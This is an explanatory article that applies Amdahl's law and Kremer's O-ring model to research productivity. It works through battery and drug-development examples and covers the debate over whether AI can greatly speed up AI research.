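# Amdahl's Law and the O-Ring Model as Accounts of Research Productivity

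## Research as a sequence of stages

Research productivity is the amount of useful new knowledge or technology that a given quantity of time and money yields. Most research projects pass through stages: someone frames a problem, designs an experiment or a product, runs tests, and checks whether the result holds up. A new tool usually improves only one or two of these stages. Two models describe how such an improvement affects the whole project: Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, which deals with time, and the O-ring model, from economics, which deals with mistakes. Artificial intelligence (AI) is already very good at some research work and of little help with other parts, so both models are now used to study how much more research results if AI makes one part far faster or better.

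Past tools suggest that greatly speeding up one research task can do little to speed up research as a whole. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, takes an example from his own field, economics, where regression analysis is a staple. Working through the matrix algebra of one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, but economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced anywhere near that much faster. He makes the same point about AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It radically improved one important task in drug design, but drug design as a whole did not become much faster. Jones observes these effects rather than measuring them, since nobody can say how quickly economics would have advanced without computers. But the gap between the speedup of the task and the speedup of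 the field is so wide that it needs an explanation.

The explanation lies in how stages combine. Research stages mostly follow one another, so the team must wait for the slow ones even when the rest take no time. Each stage also starts from the results of the one before, so a mistake anywhere can spoil the outcome. If the stages' contributions simply added up, a thousandfold gain in one stage would greatly raise total output whatever happened in the others, but research seldom works this way.

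### A three-stage example

A team developing a new battery material might work in three stages. In design, the team picks a candidate and works out how to make it. In testing, it makes samples and measures them in the laboratory. In validation, it builds the material into complete batteries and runs them until it is clear whether they last. The figures below are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

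| Stage | Duration | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 month | 0.5 |
| Testing | 2 months | 0.5 |
| Validation | 5 months | 0.25 |
| Whole attempt | 8 months | 0.0625 |

An attempt that runs to the end takes the sum of the stage durations, 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 months. The probability that an attempt succeeds is the product of the stage probabilities, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0625, or one in sixteen. If sixteen projects start together, on average eight produce a workable candidate in design, four of those pass testing, and one of the four passes validation.

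Because the stages' times add and their probabilities of success multiply, two improvements to the same stage can have very different effects. Suppose an AI system makes design instantaneous but no more reliable. An attempt then takes 7 months instead of 8 and still succeeds one time in sixteen. Suppose instead that design still takes a month but every design is workable. An attempt still takes 8 months but succeeds one time in eight, which doubles the number of successes.

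Drug development follows a similar sequence of stages over a longer period. *Business Risk Mitigation in the Development Process*, a review of work on cancer drugs, gives a total of 13.5 years: 4.5 for discovery, one for preclinical testing, 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5 for the three phases of clinical trials, and 1.5 from submission to launch. Discovery takes a third of the total, compared with an eighth for design in the battery example, so speeding it up can save a larger share of the time. But only about 10 percent of the drugs that enter the first phase of clinical trials win approval, and failures account for roughly 75 percent of development costs, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of September 2026.

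### Stages, speed and quality

A *stage* is a distinct step of a research project, such as design, testing or validation. The boundaries between stages are partly a matter of convenience. Jones calls stages "tasks" and includes both broad steps, such as collecting data or writing up results, and narrow ones that only a specialist would recognize. His list for an economics project on US government data includes getting the Census Bureau's approval at the start and completing its disclosure process at the end. Neither is what people usually mean by research, but both take time, and a tool that writes statistical code does not shorten them.

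The choice of boundaries between stages does not change the totals, as long as they are drawn consistently. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) illustrates this with a waiter. The job can be treated as one task that goes right 97 percent of the time, or as three tasks (taking the order, serving the food, collecting the check) that each go right about 99 percent of the time, which gives the same product. In the battery example, one could split validation into a two-month step and a three-month step, each with a 0.5 probability of success, and the whole attempt would still take 8 months and succeed one time in sixteen.

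*Stage speedup*, written s, is how many times faster a stage becomes. If a tool cuts testing from two months to one, then s = 2 for testing. Stage speedup does not measure how much faster the whole project becomes, which in this case shortens from 8 months to 7.

*Stage quality*, written q, is the expected fraction of full value that survives a stage. In the simplest case, as in the battery example, it is the stage's probability of success. The broader definition is Kremer's and also covers partial losses. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95 percent of the time and ruins the product otherwise, one who always loses 5 percent of the value, or one who half the time makes a mistake that reduces the value by 10 percent. All three patterns occur in research. A contaminated sample may make an experiment worthless, and a slightly noisy instrument makes every result a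 little less informative.

Stage-by-stage figures need more care for quality than for speed. The 0.25 for validation is the chance that a project passes validation once it has passed design and testing. Multiplying the stages' figures gives the right answer as long as each is defined in this way. But the 0.25 may change when an earlier stage changes, because validation often reveals a fault that was there from the beginning. *Business Risk Mitigation in the Development Process* reports that, in 142 projects at the drug company AstraZeneca, candidates that failed in the second and third phases of clinical trials commonly did so because they lacked efficacy. A more careful trial would not have made those drugs work, but choosing better ones in discovery might have raised the success rate of trials several years later. Kremer assumes that different workers' mistakes are independent, which is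 a reasonable starting point for a factory but a rougher one for a laboratory.

*Complementarity* means that improving one stage is worth more when the other stages are better. Suppose the battery team raises the quality of validation from 0.25 to 0.5. With design and testing at 0.5 each, the probability that an attempt succeeds rises from 0.0625 to 0.125, a gain of about 6 percentage points. If design and testing never failed, the same improvement would raise the probability from 0.25 to 0.5, a gain of 25 points, which is four times as large.

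Speed has this property too. Halving validation time saves two and a half months however long the other stages take, but it adds more projects per year when those stages are short. At 8 months per attempt, a team completes 1.5 projects a year, and halving validation time raises that to about 2.2. If design and testing took no time, the same change would raise the number from 2.4 to 4.8.

### Time, cost and value

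Someone who says that a tool makes research more productive may mean any of three things.

The first measure is *elapsed time per project*, the calendar time from the start of an attempt to its end, which is 8 months in the example. This is the measure that matters to a patient waiting for a treatment or a company racing a competitor.

*Cost per success* is the expected time or money spent on all attempts, including failed ones, for each success. If the battery team takes every attempt to the end, it needs on average sixteen attempts of 8 months, or 128 months of work, for one success. (A team that abandons a failed project early spends less.) Adding teams shortens the wait for a success without lowering its cost. Sixteen teams working side by side can expect one success within 8 months, but the laboratory still pays for 128 team-months. Instant design lowers the cost per success from 128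 months to 112, and flawless design lowers it to 64.

Neither figure measures the *value of the result*, which is how much a success is worth. If a tool helped a laboratory produce minor variants of known materials quickly and cheaply, both figures would improve while the results became less interesting.

The drug industry has separate figures for cost and value. *Analysis of pharma R&D productivity* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2023) covers 16 large companies from 2001 to 2020. They spent about $1.5 trillion on research and development (R&D) and launched 251 new drugs. The average company spent $6.16 billion for each new drug. That figure is a cost per success in the sense used here, because it divides the whole research budget, including spending on failures, by the number of launches. The budget also includes overheads and possibly trials that took place after approval, which may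 help to explain why the figure is more than double the commonly cited estimate of $2.6 billion. Each new drug earned an average of $7.57 billion over about eight years on the market. For seven of the 16 companies, revenue from new drugs did not cover R&D spending.

Revenue per new drug varied widely between companies. Amgen's new drugs brought in $14.96 billion each, more than five times the $2.76 billion for each of GSK's. Part of that gap exists because Amgen's drugs had been on sale longer, for an average of 9.6 years compared with 4.7 for GSK's. Per year on the market, the ratio is a little under three to one, which is still too large to ignore when comparing what research departments achieve.

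The terms in this literature are easy to confuse. Schuhmacher and colleagues call cost per new drug "efficiency" and revenue per new drug "effectiveness", and use "productivity" for the comparison of the two. Revenue is only one way to measure a drug's value. *R&D Implementation in a Department of Laboratory Medicine and Pathology*, an earlier review of the industry, ties effectiveness to how much a drug improves patients' quality of life, and a drug can greatly improve quality of life while earning little. Jones's model gives the rate of progress per dollar of research spending, and the user chooses whether to value that progress in economic output or in years of healthy life.

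### Where the two models come from

In April 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, presented a paper at a conference in Atlantic City that disputed a prediction people had been making for more than a decade. They held that single computers were near their limit and that further progress would come from linking many of them together. Amdahl (1967) reported that about 40 percent of the instructions executed in production runs went on what he called data management housekeeping, a share that had hardly changed in ten years. This work appeared to be sequential, so it could not be divided among additional processors. He thought a machine built for one purpose might halve the housekeeping but would be very unlikely to cut it to a third. Of every 100 units of the original work, then, between 13 and 20 would still have to be done sequentially, and the whole job could run at most five to seven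 times faster. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much. The 40 percent figure described the programs of the time, as HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) makes clear, but the argument holds whenever some sequential work remains. Amdahl did not think such bottlenecks were permanent, and noted that engineers had overcome one obstacle after another, but he gave a reason not to count on it: "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." The paper contains no equations, so the formula now named after him does not appear in it. Applied to research, Amdahl's law is the claim that the time a project spends in stages that did not get faster limits how much faster the whole project can become.

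The O-ring model is named after the seals in the booster rockets of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle was lost in January 1986 because it launched at a temperature at which the O-rings, one of its thousands of components, malfunctioned. The economist Michael Kremer opened his 1993 paper on why incomes vary so much between countries with the accident. Output per person in the United States was twenty times that of Bangladesh, even after adjusting for prices, and it was hard to believe that American workers were twenty times as skilled. Kremer argued that many products require a long series of tasks, and that a mistake in any one of them can destroy most of the product's value. Small differences in skill at each task then compound into large differences in output. He also assumed that quantity cannot replace quality within one production line, so that a restaurant cannot replace one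 good chef with two mediocre ones. When applied to research, a project's expected value under the O-ring model is the product of the quality achieved at every stage, so one poor stage greatly reduces the value of the whole project however good the others are.

Amdahl and Kremer were not writing about research, but Jones uses both arguments in his account of R&D as clues to how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest. Amdahl's law covers only elapsed time, while the O-ring model covers only the chance of success and the value that survives. The time per success depends on both, since the battery team's 128 months are 8 months per attempt multiplied by 16 attempts.

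## The time limit: Amdahl's law applied to research

Amdahl's law gives the speedup of a whole project when a tool speeds up part of it, and the limit on that speedup. For the battery team, the law concerns only the 8 months that each attempt takes.

### The formula and its ceiling

Let the original duration of a project be 1. A fraction p of that time, the accelerated share, goes to stages that a tool speeds up, and the rest, 1 − p, goes to stages that it leaves as they were. If the tool makes its stages s times faster, they now take p/s. The other stages still take 1 − p, so the new duration is (1 − p) + p/s. The overall speedup S is the old duration divided by the new one:

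S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, the project still takes at least 1 − p, so S can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

Suppose a tool makes half of a project ten times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original time, a speedup of 1.82. However fast the tool becomes, the speedup cannot exceed 2. If the same tool covers nine tenths of the project, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its original time, a speedup of 5.26, and the limit is 10.

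| Accelerated share (p) | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once a tool is fast, making it even faster adds little. At p = 0.5, raising s from 10 to 100 increases the overall speedup by about 9 percent. Extending the tenfold tool from half of the project to nine tenths almost triples the overall speedup.

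The top row of the table shows the design stage of the battery example, which takes 1 month of 8, so even instant design gives a speedup of only 1.14. Halving the five months of validation gives a larger speedup, 8/5.5 = 1.45. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies the same arithmetic to biomedicine. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5 percent of a project's timeline, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5 percent. The 5 percent is an illustration, not a measurement, but a reader who thinks it too low can put in another number.

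When several stages speed up by different amounts, the project's new duration, as a fraction of the original, is the sum of each stage's original share of the time divided by that stage's speedup. Stages are complementary in speed, so each further stage that speeds up brings a larger proportional gain than the one before. If a project has four equal stages that become instant one at a time, the overall speedup is 1.33 after the first, 2 after the second, 4 after the third and unlimited after the fourth. A field in which AI has taken over half of the work and only doubled the pace may therefore be close to much larger gains, provided that the other half can also be sped up.

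### Two meanings of "serial"

Engineers often call 1 − p the serial fraction, a term that has caused confusion. Amdahl used "serial" to describe work that a computer could not split among several processors, but people discussing research often use it for any work that a given tool does not speed up.

A five-month endurance test of one battery is serial in Amdahl's sense. Each charging cycle has to follow the last, so ten technicians cannot finish the test in two weeks, but a method that wears batteries out faster would shorten it. Interviewing 500 patients is parallel, because a hospital can divide the interviews among as many interviewers as it can hire, but a program that writes statistical code would not speed them up.

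A company can run many copies of an AI system and can also run each copy faster than a person works. Extra copies don't speed up a chain of reasoning in which every step depends on the one before, but a copy that reasons a hundred times faster finishes the chain in a hundredth of the time. For the same project, p, the fraction of the work that can be sped up, therefore differs between a tool that adds researchers and one that makes them faster. The serial steps in research won't necessarily stay slow when AI does them.

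### When to measure the accelerated share

The p in Amdahl's formula is a share of the original time, so it has to describe the work as it was before the tool arrived. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) shows how large the error can be otherwise. In its example, a program on ten processors spends 40 percent of its running time on parallel work. Putting 0.4 into the formula gives a speedup of about 1.6. But if the program runs for 10 seconds, 4 of them on parallel work, a single processor would have needed 40 seconds for that work and 6 for the rest, or 46 in total. The true speedup is 4.6, and the true p is 40/46, or 0.87.

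A research group could easily make this mistake. Suppose it already uses software that makes data analysis ten times faster, and a survey of its working week finds that analysis takes 40 percent of the time. Analysis took 87 percent before the software came. If f is the share of time measured afterwards, the original share is

p = fs / ((1 − f) + fs)

The survey is still the right starting point for a question about the future. Analysis now takes 40 percent of the group's time, so even software that made it instantaneous could speed the group up by at most another factor of 1.67.

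### Four premises behind the limit

The formula is simple algebra and nobody disputes it. To conclude from it that AI cannot greatly speed up research, one also has to accept four premises:

- Each stage involves a fixed amount of work, however cheap that work becomes.
- Stages do not overlap.
- More or better work in one stage cannot replace work in another.
- Some stages with a substantial share of the time stay slow.

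If all four hold, the conclusion follows. In real research, the first three fail often enough that much of the argument depends on the last.

### Cheap stages attract more work

People who get a faster tool often do more with it instead of finishing early. Gustafson (1988) made this reply to Amdahl in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, writing for a group at Sandia National Laboratories that had run three engineering simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial parts took 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the running time. For those percentages, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but the group reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. Gustafson argued that scientists hardly ever run a problem of fixed size on a bigger machine. They choose a finer grid or more time steps until the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait, and the serial parts, such as loading the program,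 do not grow with the problem.

He therefore held the running time fixed and let the work grow. If f is again the share of the new running time spent in the accelerated stage, the *scaled speedup* is (1 − f) + fs. For f = 0.5 and s = 10, it is 0.5 + 5 = 5.5.

A hypothetical chemistry laboratory spends three months simulating molecules and three months making and testing the best of them. Simulation then becomes ten times faster. If the chemists simulate the same molecules as before, they finish in 3.3 months instead of 6, a speedup of 1.82 under Amdahl's law. If they keep simulating for three months, they cover ten times as many molecules. The old software would have needed 30 months for that, plus 3 for the laboratory work, so they do 33 months of work in 6, a speedup of 5.5 under Gustafson's law.

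Shi showed that Amdahl's formula holds for Gustafson's results, which Gustafson had presented as a case in which Amdahl's assumptions fail. Gustafson had measured his serial percentages after the speedup. When Shi converted them to shares of the time that one processor would have needed, Amdahl's formula gave the same speedups of 1,016 to 1,020. Lu (2026) does the same conversion in general form in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*. Gustafson had changed the project to which the formula applies, choosing a larger one that nobody would have attempted with the old tool.

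The figure of 5.5 measures the amount of work done, and ten times as much simulation may not be ten times as valuable. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a technical report from the same month as Gustafson's article, distinguishes doing more work from solving a larger problem. In many scientific calculations, the work grows faster than the size of the problem. If it grows with the cube of the size, a problem that takes ten times the work is only about 2.2 times as large.

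Lu uses the term *value-scalable* for the part of a workload where more computing keeps improving the result. In his examples from computer graphics, extra computing adds almost nothing to a scene drawn the traditional way once the resolution and visible surfaces are fixed, even though the job divides easily among processors. When a program traces the paths of light rays instead, each additional ray improves the picture slightly. Research has both kinds of stage. An economist learns nothing from rerunning a correct regression a thousand times, but simulating a thousand more molecules may turn up a better one.

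Even then, the chemists can make and test only as many molecules as before. The extra simulation helps if the software ranks molecules well enough that the few they test are better than the few they tested before. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay makes this point about AI systems that propose drug candidates, and suggests checking the ranking by putting two or three low-ranked candidates through the same experiments to see whether the top-ranked ones do better.

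A stage can also require more work when a failure forces the team to repeat it, which Amdahl's formula leaves out.

### Overlapping stages

If two stages run in parallel, the project takes only as long as the longer one. With p = 0.9 and s = 10, the accelerated stages take 0.09 of the original time and the others take 0.1. Running them one after the other gives the speedup of 5.26, while running them fully in parallel gives 10, which is the ceiling. Overlap can therefore help a project reach the ceiling but cannot raise it. Amdahl's limit of five to seven times already allowed for overlap, since it applied even if a separate processor did the housekeeping. He added that the processor doing the rest of the work then needed to be only three to four times as fast as the housekeeping one, beyond which any extra speed would be wasted.

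Overlap between tasks can also make the formula overestimate the speedup. If a doctoral student writes her analysis code while waiting for an ethics committee, a tool that writes the code in a minute reduces her working hours but doesn't finish the project any sooner. The shares in the formula therefore have to be shares of the time that delays the end of the project.

The battery team could design and test its next candidate while the current one is in validation. Each attempt would still take 8 months, but one would finish every 5 months. Instant design would then not increase the number of attempts per year, because validation alone limits the rate.

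### Substitution between stages: the dispute over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by Eli Lifland and others, describes how AI could come to outperform people at every cognitive task. It first estimates how long each step would take human researchers without AI help or additional computing power. The median estimates are about 3.4 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, another 19 years to a superintelligent AI researcher, and another 95 years to general superintelligence. It then estimates that AI would shorten this total of more than a century to a few years by speeding up the work 5 times with the superhuman coder, 25 times with the superhuman researcher, 250 times with the superintelligent researcher, and 2,000 times with general superintelligence.

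An essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, objects that speedups above 1,000 are possible only if practically every detail of the research process speeds up. The formula supports this, since a speedup of 2,000 needs an unaccelerated share below 0.05 percent, or one hour in a working year of 2,000 hours. The essay also points out that building an AI model takes much more than experiments, including collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs, and testing for safety. Some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest.

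The forecasters had answered the objection in advance. They imagined an AI system that is far better than people at choosing experiments but worse at carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of the researchers' time and gets no faster, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of 2. But researchers learn more from well-chosen experiments, so the laboratory needs fewer of them, and progress could more than double. This is a fair reply to a limit of 2, but the essay argues that it does not justify a speedup of 2,000. AI research consists of many different activities, and good choices in one will not make up for slowness in all the others. Choosing experiments well is also an advanced skill, which AI systems will probably acquire later than the ability to carry them out.

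In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt took the idea of substitution further. He argued that researchers can often put more labor into whatever is holding up the work, and that much better judgment and flawless execution could make experiments on a fixed stock of computer chips over 100 times more useful. He reasoned that the best employee of an AI company probably uses computing power ten times better than the median one, so an AI system two such tenfold gaps ahead of the best employee would use it 100 times better. This extrapolates far beyond anything observed in people, and Greenblatt questioned whether there is that much room for better judgment.

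The essay accepts that speed and numbers can partly replace quality, for instance when a system generates many answers and keeps the best. That works only with a reliable way to recognize the best answer, and many fast researchers who choose poor experiments might achieve little. Very large speedups also require that this substitution not have strongly diminishing returns in any important group of activities. Amdahl's law describes the extreme case in which no substitution is possible, and economists have a more general formula that covers partial substitution.

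Another commenter suggested that human researchers may be slow because they are especially bad at one crucial step, and that AI might be especially good at it. In the commenter's example, 199 activities take people one year and the last takes them 100 years. An AI system that is half as good as people at the 199 and a hundred times better at the last would do in about 2 years what takes people 100. The example is consistent with Amdahl's law because the step that speeds up takes almost all of the original time. The essay's author replied that no single step dominates AI research in this way, and asked which step it could be. The author's own example had 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the work. If AI gives little help with ten of them, at least 1 percent of the work stays slow and the speedup cannot exceed a factor of 100.

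After Greenblatt's answer to this example, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* withdrew the expectation that Amdahl's law would limit progress once each milestone was reached. The forecast defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that can do the whole job of the best human researchers, only faster and in many copies. Greenblatt's figures were 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. Such a system would also do the ten stubborn activities 30 times faster, even if it were no better than people at them and extra copies were useless, so the ceiling would rise from 100 to 3,000. The author had taken "superhuman AI researcher" to mean a system that does what people with that job title do, but Greenblatt thought it would probably have to match or beat people at basically everything except vision.

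On that reading, the difficulty comes earlier. Somebody has to build a system that good at nearly everything without having one to help, and the author thought this might take longer than the forecast allows. Greenblatt thought the forecast's speedups were too high and its estimates of unaided human time somewhat too long, so on balance he expected progress to be slower than forecast.

The follow-up drew another argument for large speedups. An AI company with only 300 mediocre researchers, working at a hundredth of normal speed, would surely fall far behind a normal company with the same chips, so a company with many excellent and very fast researchers should pull far ahead. Amdahl's formula gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. If researchers' own work takes half of a project's time, slowing that work a hundredfold makes the project take 50.5 times as long, while speeding it up a hundredfold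 makes the project only 1.98 times faster. The thought experiment shows that researchers matter, which both sides accept, but not how long a project would take if they were infinitely fast. Greenblatt and the author eventually agreed that much depends on this remaining time, and above all on how far clever researchers can work around limited computing power.

### Whether some stages stay slow

In biomedicine, the remainder includes waiting 12 to 18 months between submitting a grant application and receiving the award, breeding mice for many months, recruiting patients over years, getting committee approval for human and animal studies, and going through peer review. Blekhman lists these steps and writes that AI currently improves almost none of them.

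These stages are slow for different reasons, and some could change quickly. A study of ageing in mice has to wait for the mice to age, but a funding agency could decide on a proposal in four weeks, as Blekhman urges. He also describes a San Francisco startup, Capable, which announced a laboratory that goes from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs. The company also built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speedup came from reorganizing the laboratory, not from AI. That seems right, but the case is also evidence against the premise that slow stages stay slow. Once design takes hours, the remaining gains come from shortening the wait for animal tests, so a company has good reason to spend money on that. The 24-hour figure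 is the company's own and covers only the time to the first data, which come years before an approved drug.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) is the most detailed recent case for a lasting limit on software research, which does not involve experiments on mice. Trammell wrote it for Epoch AI, a research institute where he is head of economics. The proposed limit is the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. Doubling a factory's inputs at least doubles its output, because one can build a second factory, but two research teams that make the same discovery are worth little more than one. Extra researchers help only as far as a laboratory can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

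Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. However many of today's engineers joined the effort, they could not double productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once. Trammell calls tools of this kind *parallelization technology*. In his model, the scarcer of researchers and parallelization technology limits research. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, and that automation could reverse this.

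AI research faces the same limit in two ways. Some calculations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but do not make a single experiment faster. A million AI researchers must also learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI systems may be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share everything they find. Trammell expects easier coordination to bring a large one-time improvement but not to remove the limit.

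Unlike Amdahl's ceiling, Trammell's rises as tools improve, and how quickly it rises determines what happens after automation. If parallelization technology keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, progress accelerates as explosively as standard economic models predict. If it falls behind them but still improves faster than technology in general, progress also explodes, but more slowly. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. Trammell does not claim to know which case holds, and he notes that hardly anyone has studied the question. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when additional agents stop helping. His limit applies to the number of researchers, not their ability, and he expects AI systems to improve in judgment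 much faster than people can.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, identifies human judgment as the slow part. He models a task as many small decisions, a fraction ν of which are novel, meaning that an AI agent cannot predict what the person in charge would want. The person has to specify those decisions, divide up the task, check the output and correct errors. If the effort for each of these grows in proportion to the size of the task, doubling the task doubles the human effort, however good the agent is. Better agents do reduce the effort per decision. In Liang's simulations, with 30 percent of decisions novel, a much more capable agent cut this effort from 0.84 to 0.36, where 1 is the effort of specifying one novel decision. The simulations show what the assumptions imply but, as Liang says, do not prove them.

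The novel fraction, ν, corresponds to 1 − p in Amdahl's law, so the maximum speedup is 1/ν. This holds only if novel decisions take no longer than routine ones. If 10 percent of decisions are novel and each takes three times as long as a routine one, they take up 25 percent of the time, and the maximum speedup is 4 instead of 10.

Liang applies the idea to a prediction by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If 90 percent of scientific labor is routine and 10 percent is a chain of insights, each building on the last, the maximum speedup is about 10. Liang considers this a match for the prediction, but it matches only the ten-year end of the range. A century of progress in five years would need a speedup of 20, which is possible only if the chain of insights makes up at most 5 percent of the labor. The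 90 and 10 percent are also assumptions, and a modest change in them would greatly change the maximum speedup.

In Liang's model, coordination between people adds to the delay because each team member's output has to fit with everyone else's, and AI agents increase the amount of output. For a task of 5,000 decisions, agents that multiply each person's output by ten reduce the best team size from 100 people to 18, but the time to finish falls only from 100 units to 55. These figures depend on coordination delays that Liang chose for illustration.

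The chain of insights is serial only in Amdahl's original sense. Liang accepts that an AI system that thinks 100 times faster than a person could get through a year's worth of the chain in a few days, although adding more systems would not help. He says his model is most likely to be overturned by an agent that learns during a task, so that decisions that were novel at the start become routine before the end. Human effort would then grow much more slowly than the task. As of March 2026, he knew of no system that learned this way.

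## The quality limit: the O-ring model applied to research

A project that finishes early is worth nothing if its result is wrong. The O-ring model describes how mistakes at each stage reduce the project's expected value, and it leaves out time.

### Kremer's production function

Kremer considers a firm whose product requires n tasks, with one worker on each. Its expected output is

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

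- E(y) is expected output, the average over many attempts.
- k is the firm's capital, such as its machines, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly output responds to capital.
- q₁ to qₙ are the qualities of the n tasks, each defined in the same way as stage quality.
- B is the output per worker when the firm has one unit of capital and nobody makes a mistake.

Kremer drops capital in part of his paper by setting α to zero, which makes k^α equal to 1. For a research project, n × B is then the value of a project in which nothing goes wrong. If V stands for that full value,

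expected value = V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Among projects with the same V, expected value is therefore proportional to the product of the stage qualities.

Kremer's three readings of q = 0.95 (a 5 percent chance of ruin, a certain loss of 5 percent, or an even chance of losing 10 percent) give the same expected value but different risks. A project with ten such stages keeps 60 percent of V on average. If any mistake ruins the project, it has a 60 percent chance of keeping its full value and a 40 percent chance of keeping none. If every stage loses 5 percent, it always ends with 60 percent. If each stage has an even chance of losing 10 percent, it usually ends with between half and three quarters. Kremer assumes that firms care only about the average, which suits a funder with hundreds of projects better than a doctoral student with one.

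Kremer's rule that quantity cannot replace quality applies only within one chain of tasks. A firm can set up as many chains as it likes, so a laboratory with an unreliable analyst can still get more successes by running more projects. But running more projects does not make each one more likely to succeed, and neither does hiring a second unreliable analyst to share the work.

### How small differences compound

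The table shows the fraction of full value that survives when every stage has the same quality.

| Quality of each stage | 3 stages | 10 stages | 30 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

With ten stages, a team that succeeds at each stage with probability 0.99 produces 2.6 times as much as a team at 0.90. Someone who watched both teams at only one stage might not expect so large a difference. One bad stage can also do as much damage as many slightly flawed ones. Collins (2013) points out in *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development* that a worker who fails half the time halves the output of nine colleagues who never fail.

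Compounding also affects how ambitious a project should be. Kremer lets firms choose the number of tasks and finds that those with better workers choose more complicated products. Suppose that one more stage would raise a project's full value per researcher by 8 percent. A team with a quality of 0.95 at every stage would gain from adding it, because 1.08 × 0.95 is about 1.03, but a team at 0.90 would lose, because 1.08 × 0.90 is about 0.97. This calculation applies when the extra stage adds a new source of possible mistakes, such as a second experiment, and not when two people divide an existing stage.

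### The ceiling on improving one stage

If a tool makes stage i perfect, the stage's quality rises from qᵢ to 1, and the expected value of the project rises by a factor of 1/qᵢ. This is the largest gain possible from improving the quality of that stage, and it is the counterpart of Amdahl's ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

In the battery example, design has a quality of 0.5, so perfecting it would double the success rate. Validation has a quality of only 0.25, so perfecting it would quadruple the success rate to one in four and cut the work per success from 128 months to 32. To achieve this, the team would need better materials or better ways of building them into batteries, because a stricter test would not make the batteries last longer.

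A stage can have a low ceiling for time and a high one for quality, as battery design does (1.14 and 2, respectively). The reverse is true of a stage that takes most of a project's time but already has a 95 percent chance of going right. Perfecting it would add at most about 5 percent to the project's expected value, while speeding it up could save years.

The ceiling applies to the gains from avoiding mistakes. Collins argues that modern growth comes mainly from great ideas and only secondarily from avoiding errors. In the formula, a better idea raises V, which has no upper limit. A tool that helped the battery team think of a material worth ten times as much would multiply expected value by ten, even if every stage failed as often as before.

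### Why the model is not a minimum rule

The Challenger accident suggests that a project is only as good as its worst stage, and readers of Kremer sometimes interpret his model that way. Charles Jones (2010), who is not the Jones who wrote *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, describes Kremer's model in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* as the extreme case in which inputs combine in a "Leontief fashion". In a Leontief production function, output equals the scarcest input. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, use a true minimum rule to explain why workers specialize. They set total output equal to the output of the least productive task, Y = min Y(s), where Y(s) is the output of task s.

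Jones's description is fair for quantities. A factory that makes 100 engines and 80 sets of brakes can finish 80 cars. The same rule applies to the battery team when it overlaps its projects, because validation can handle only one candidate every five months, however many designs are waiting. But in Kremer's model the qualities of the tasks multiply. The battery team therefore succeeds one time in sixteen, not one time in four, which is the rate of its worst stage and the result a minimum rule would give.

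The two rules also give different advice about what to improve:

| Change | Product of qualities | Minimum of qualities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Design from 0.5 to 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Validation from 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Validation from 0.25 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Design and testing from 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the O-ring model, doubling the quality of any stage doubles the result, as does any combination of improvements whose factors multiply to two. A team that cannot improve its worst stage can therefore still get a better result by improving other stages. Under the minimum rule, better design does not help as long as validation is worse.

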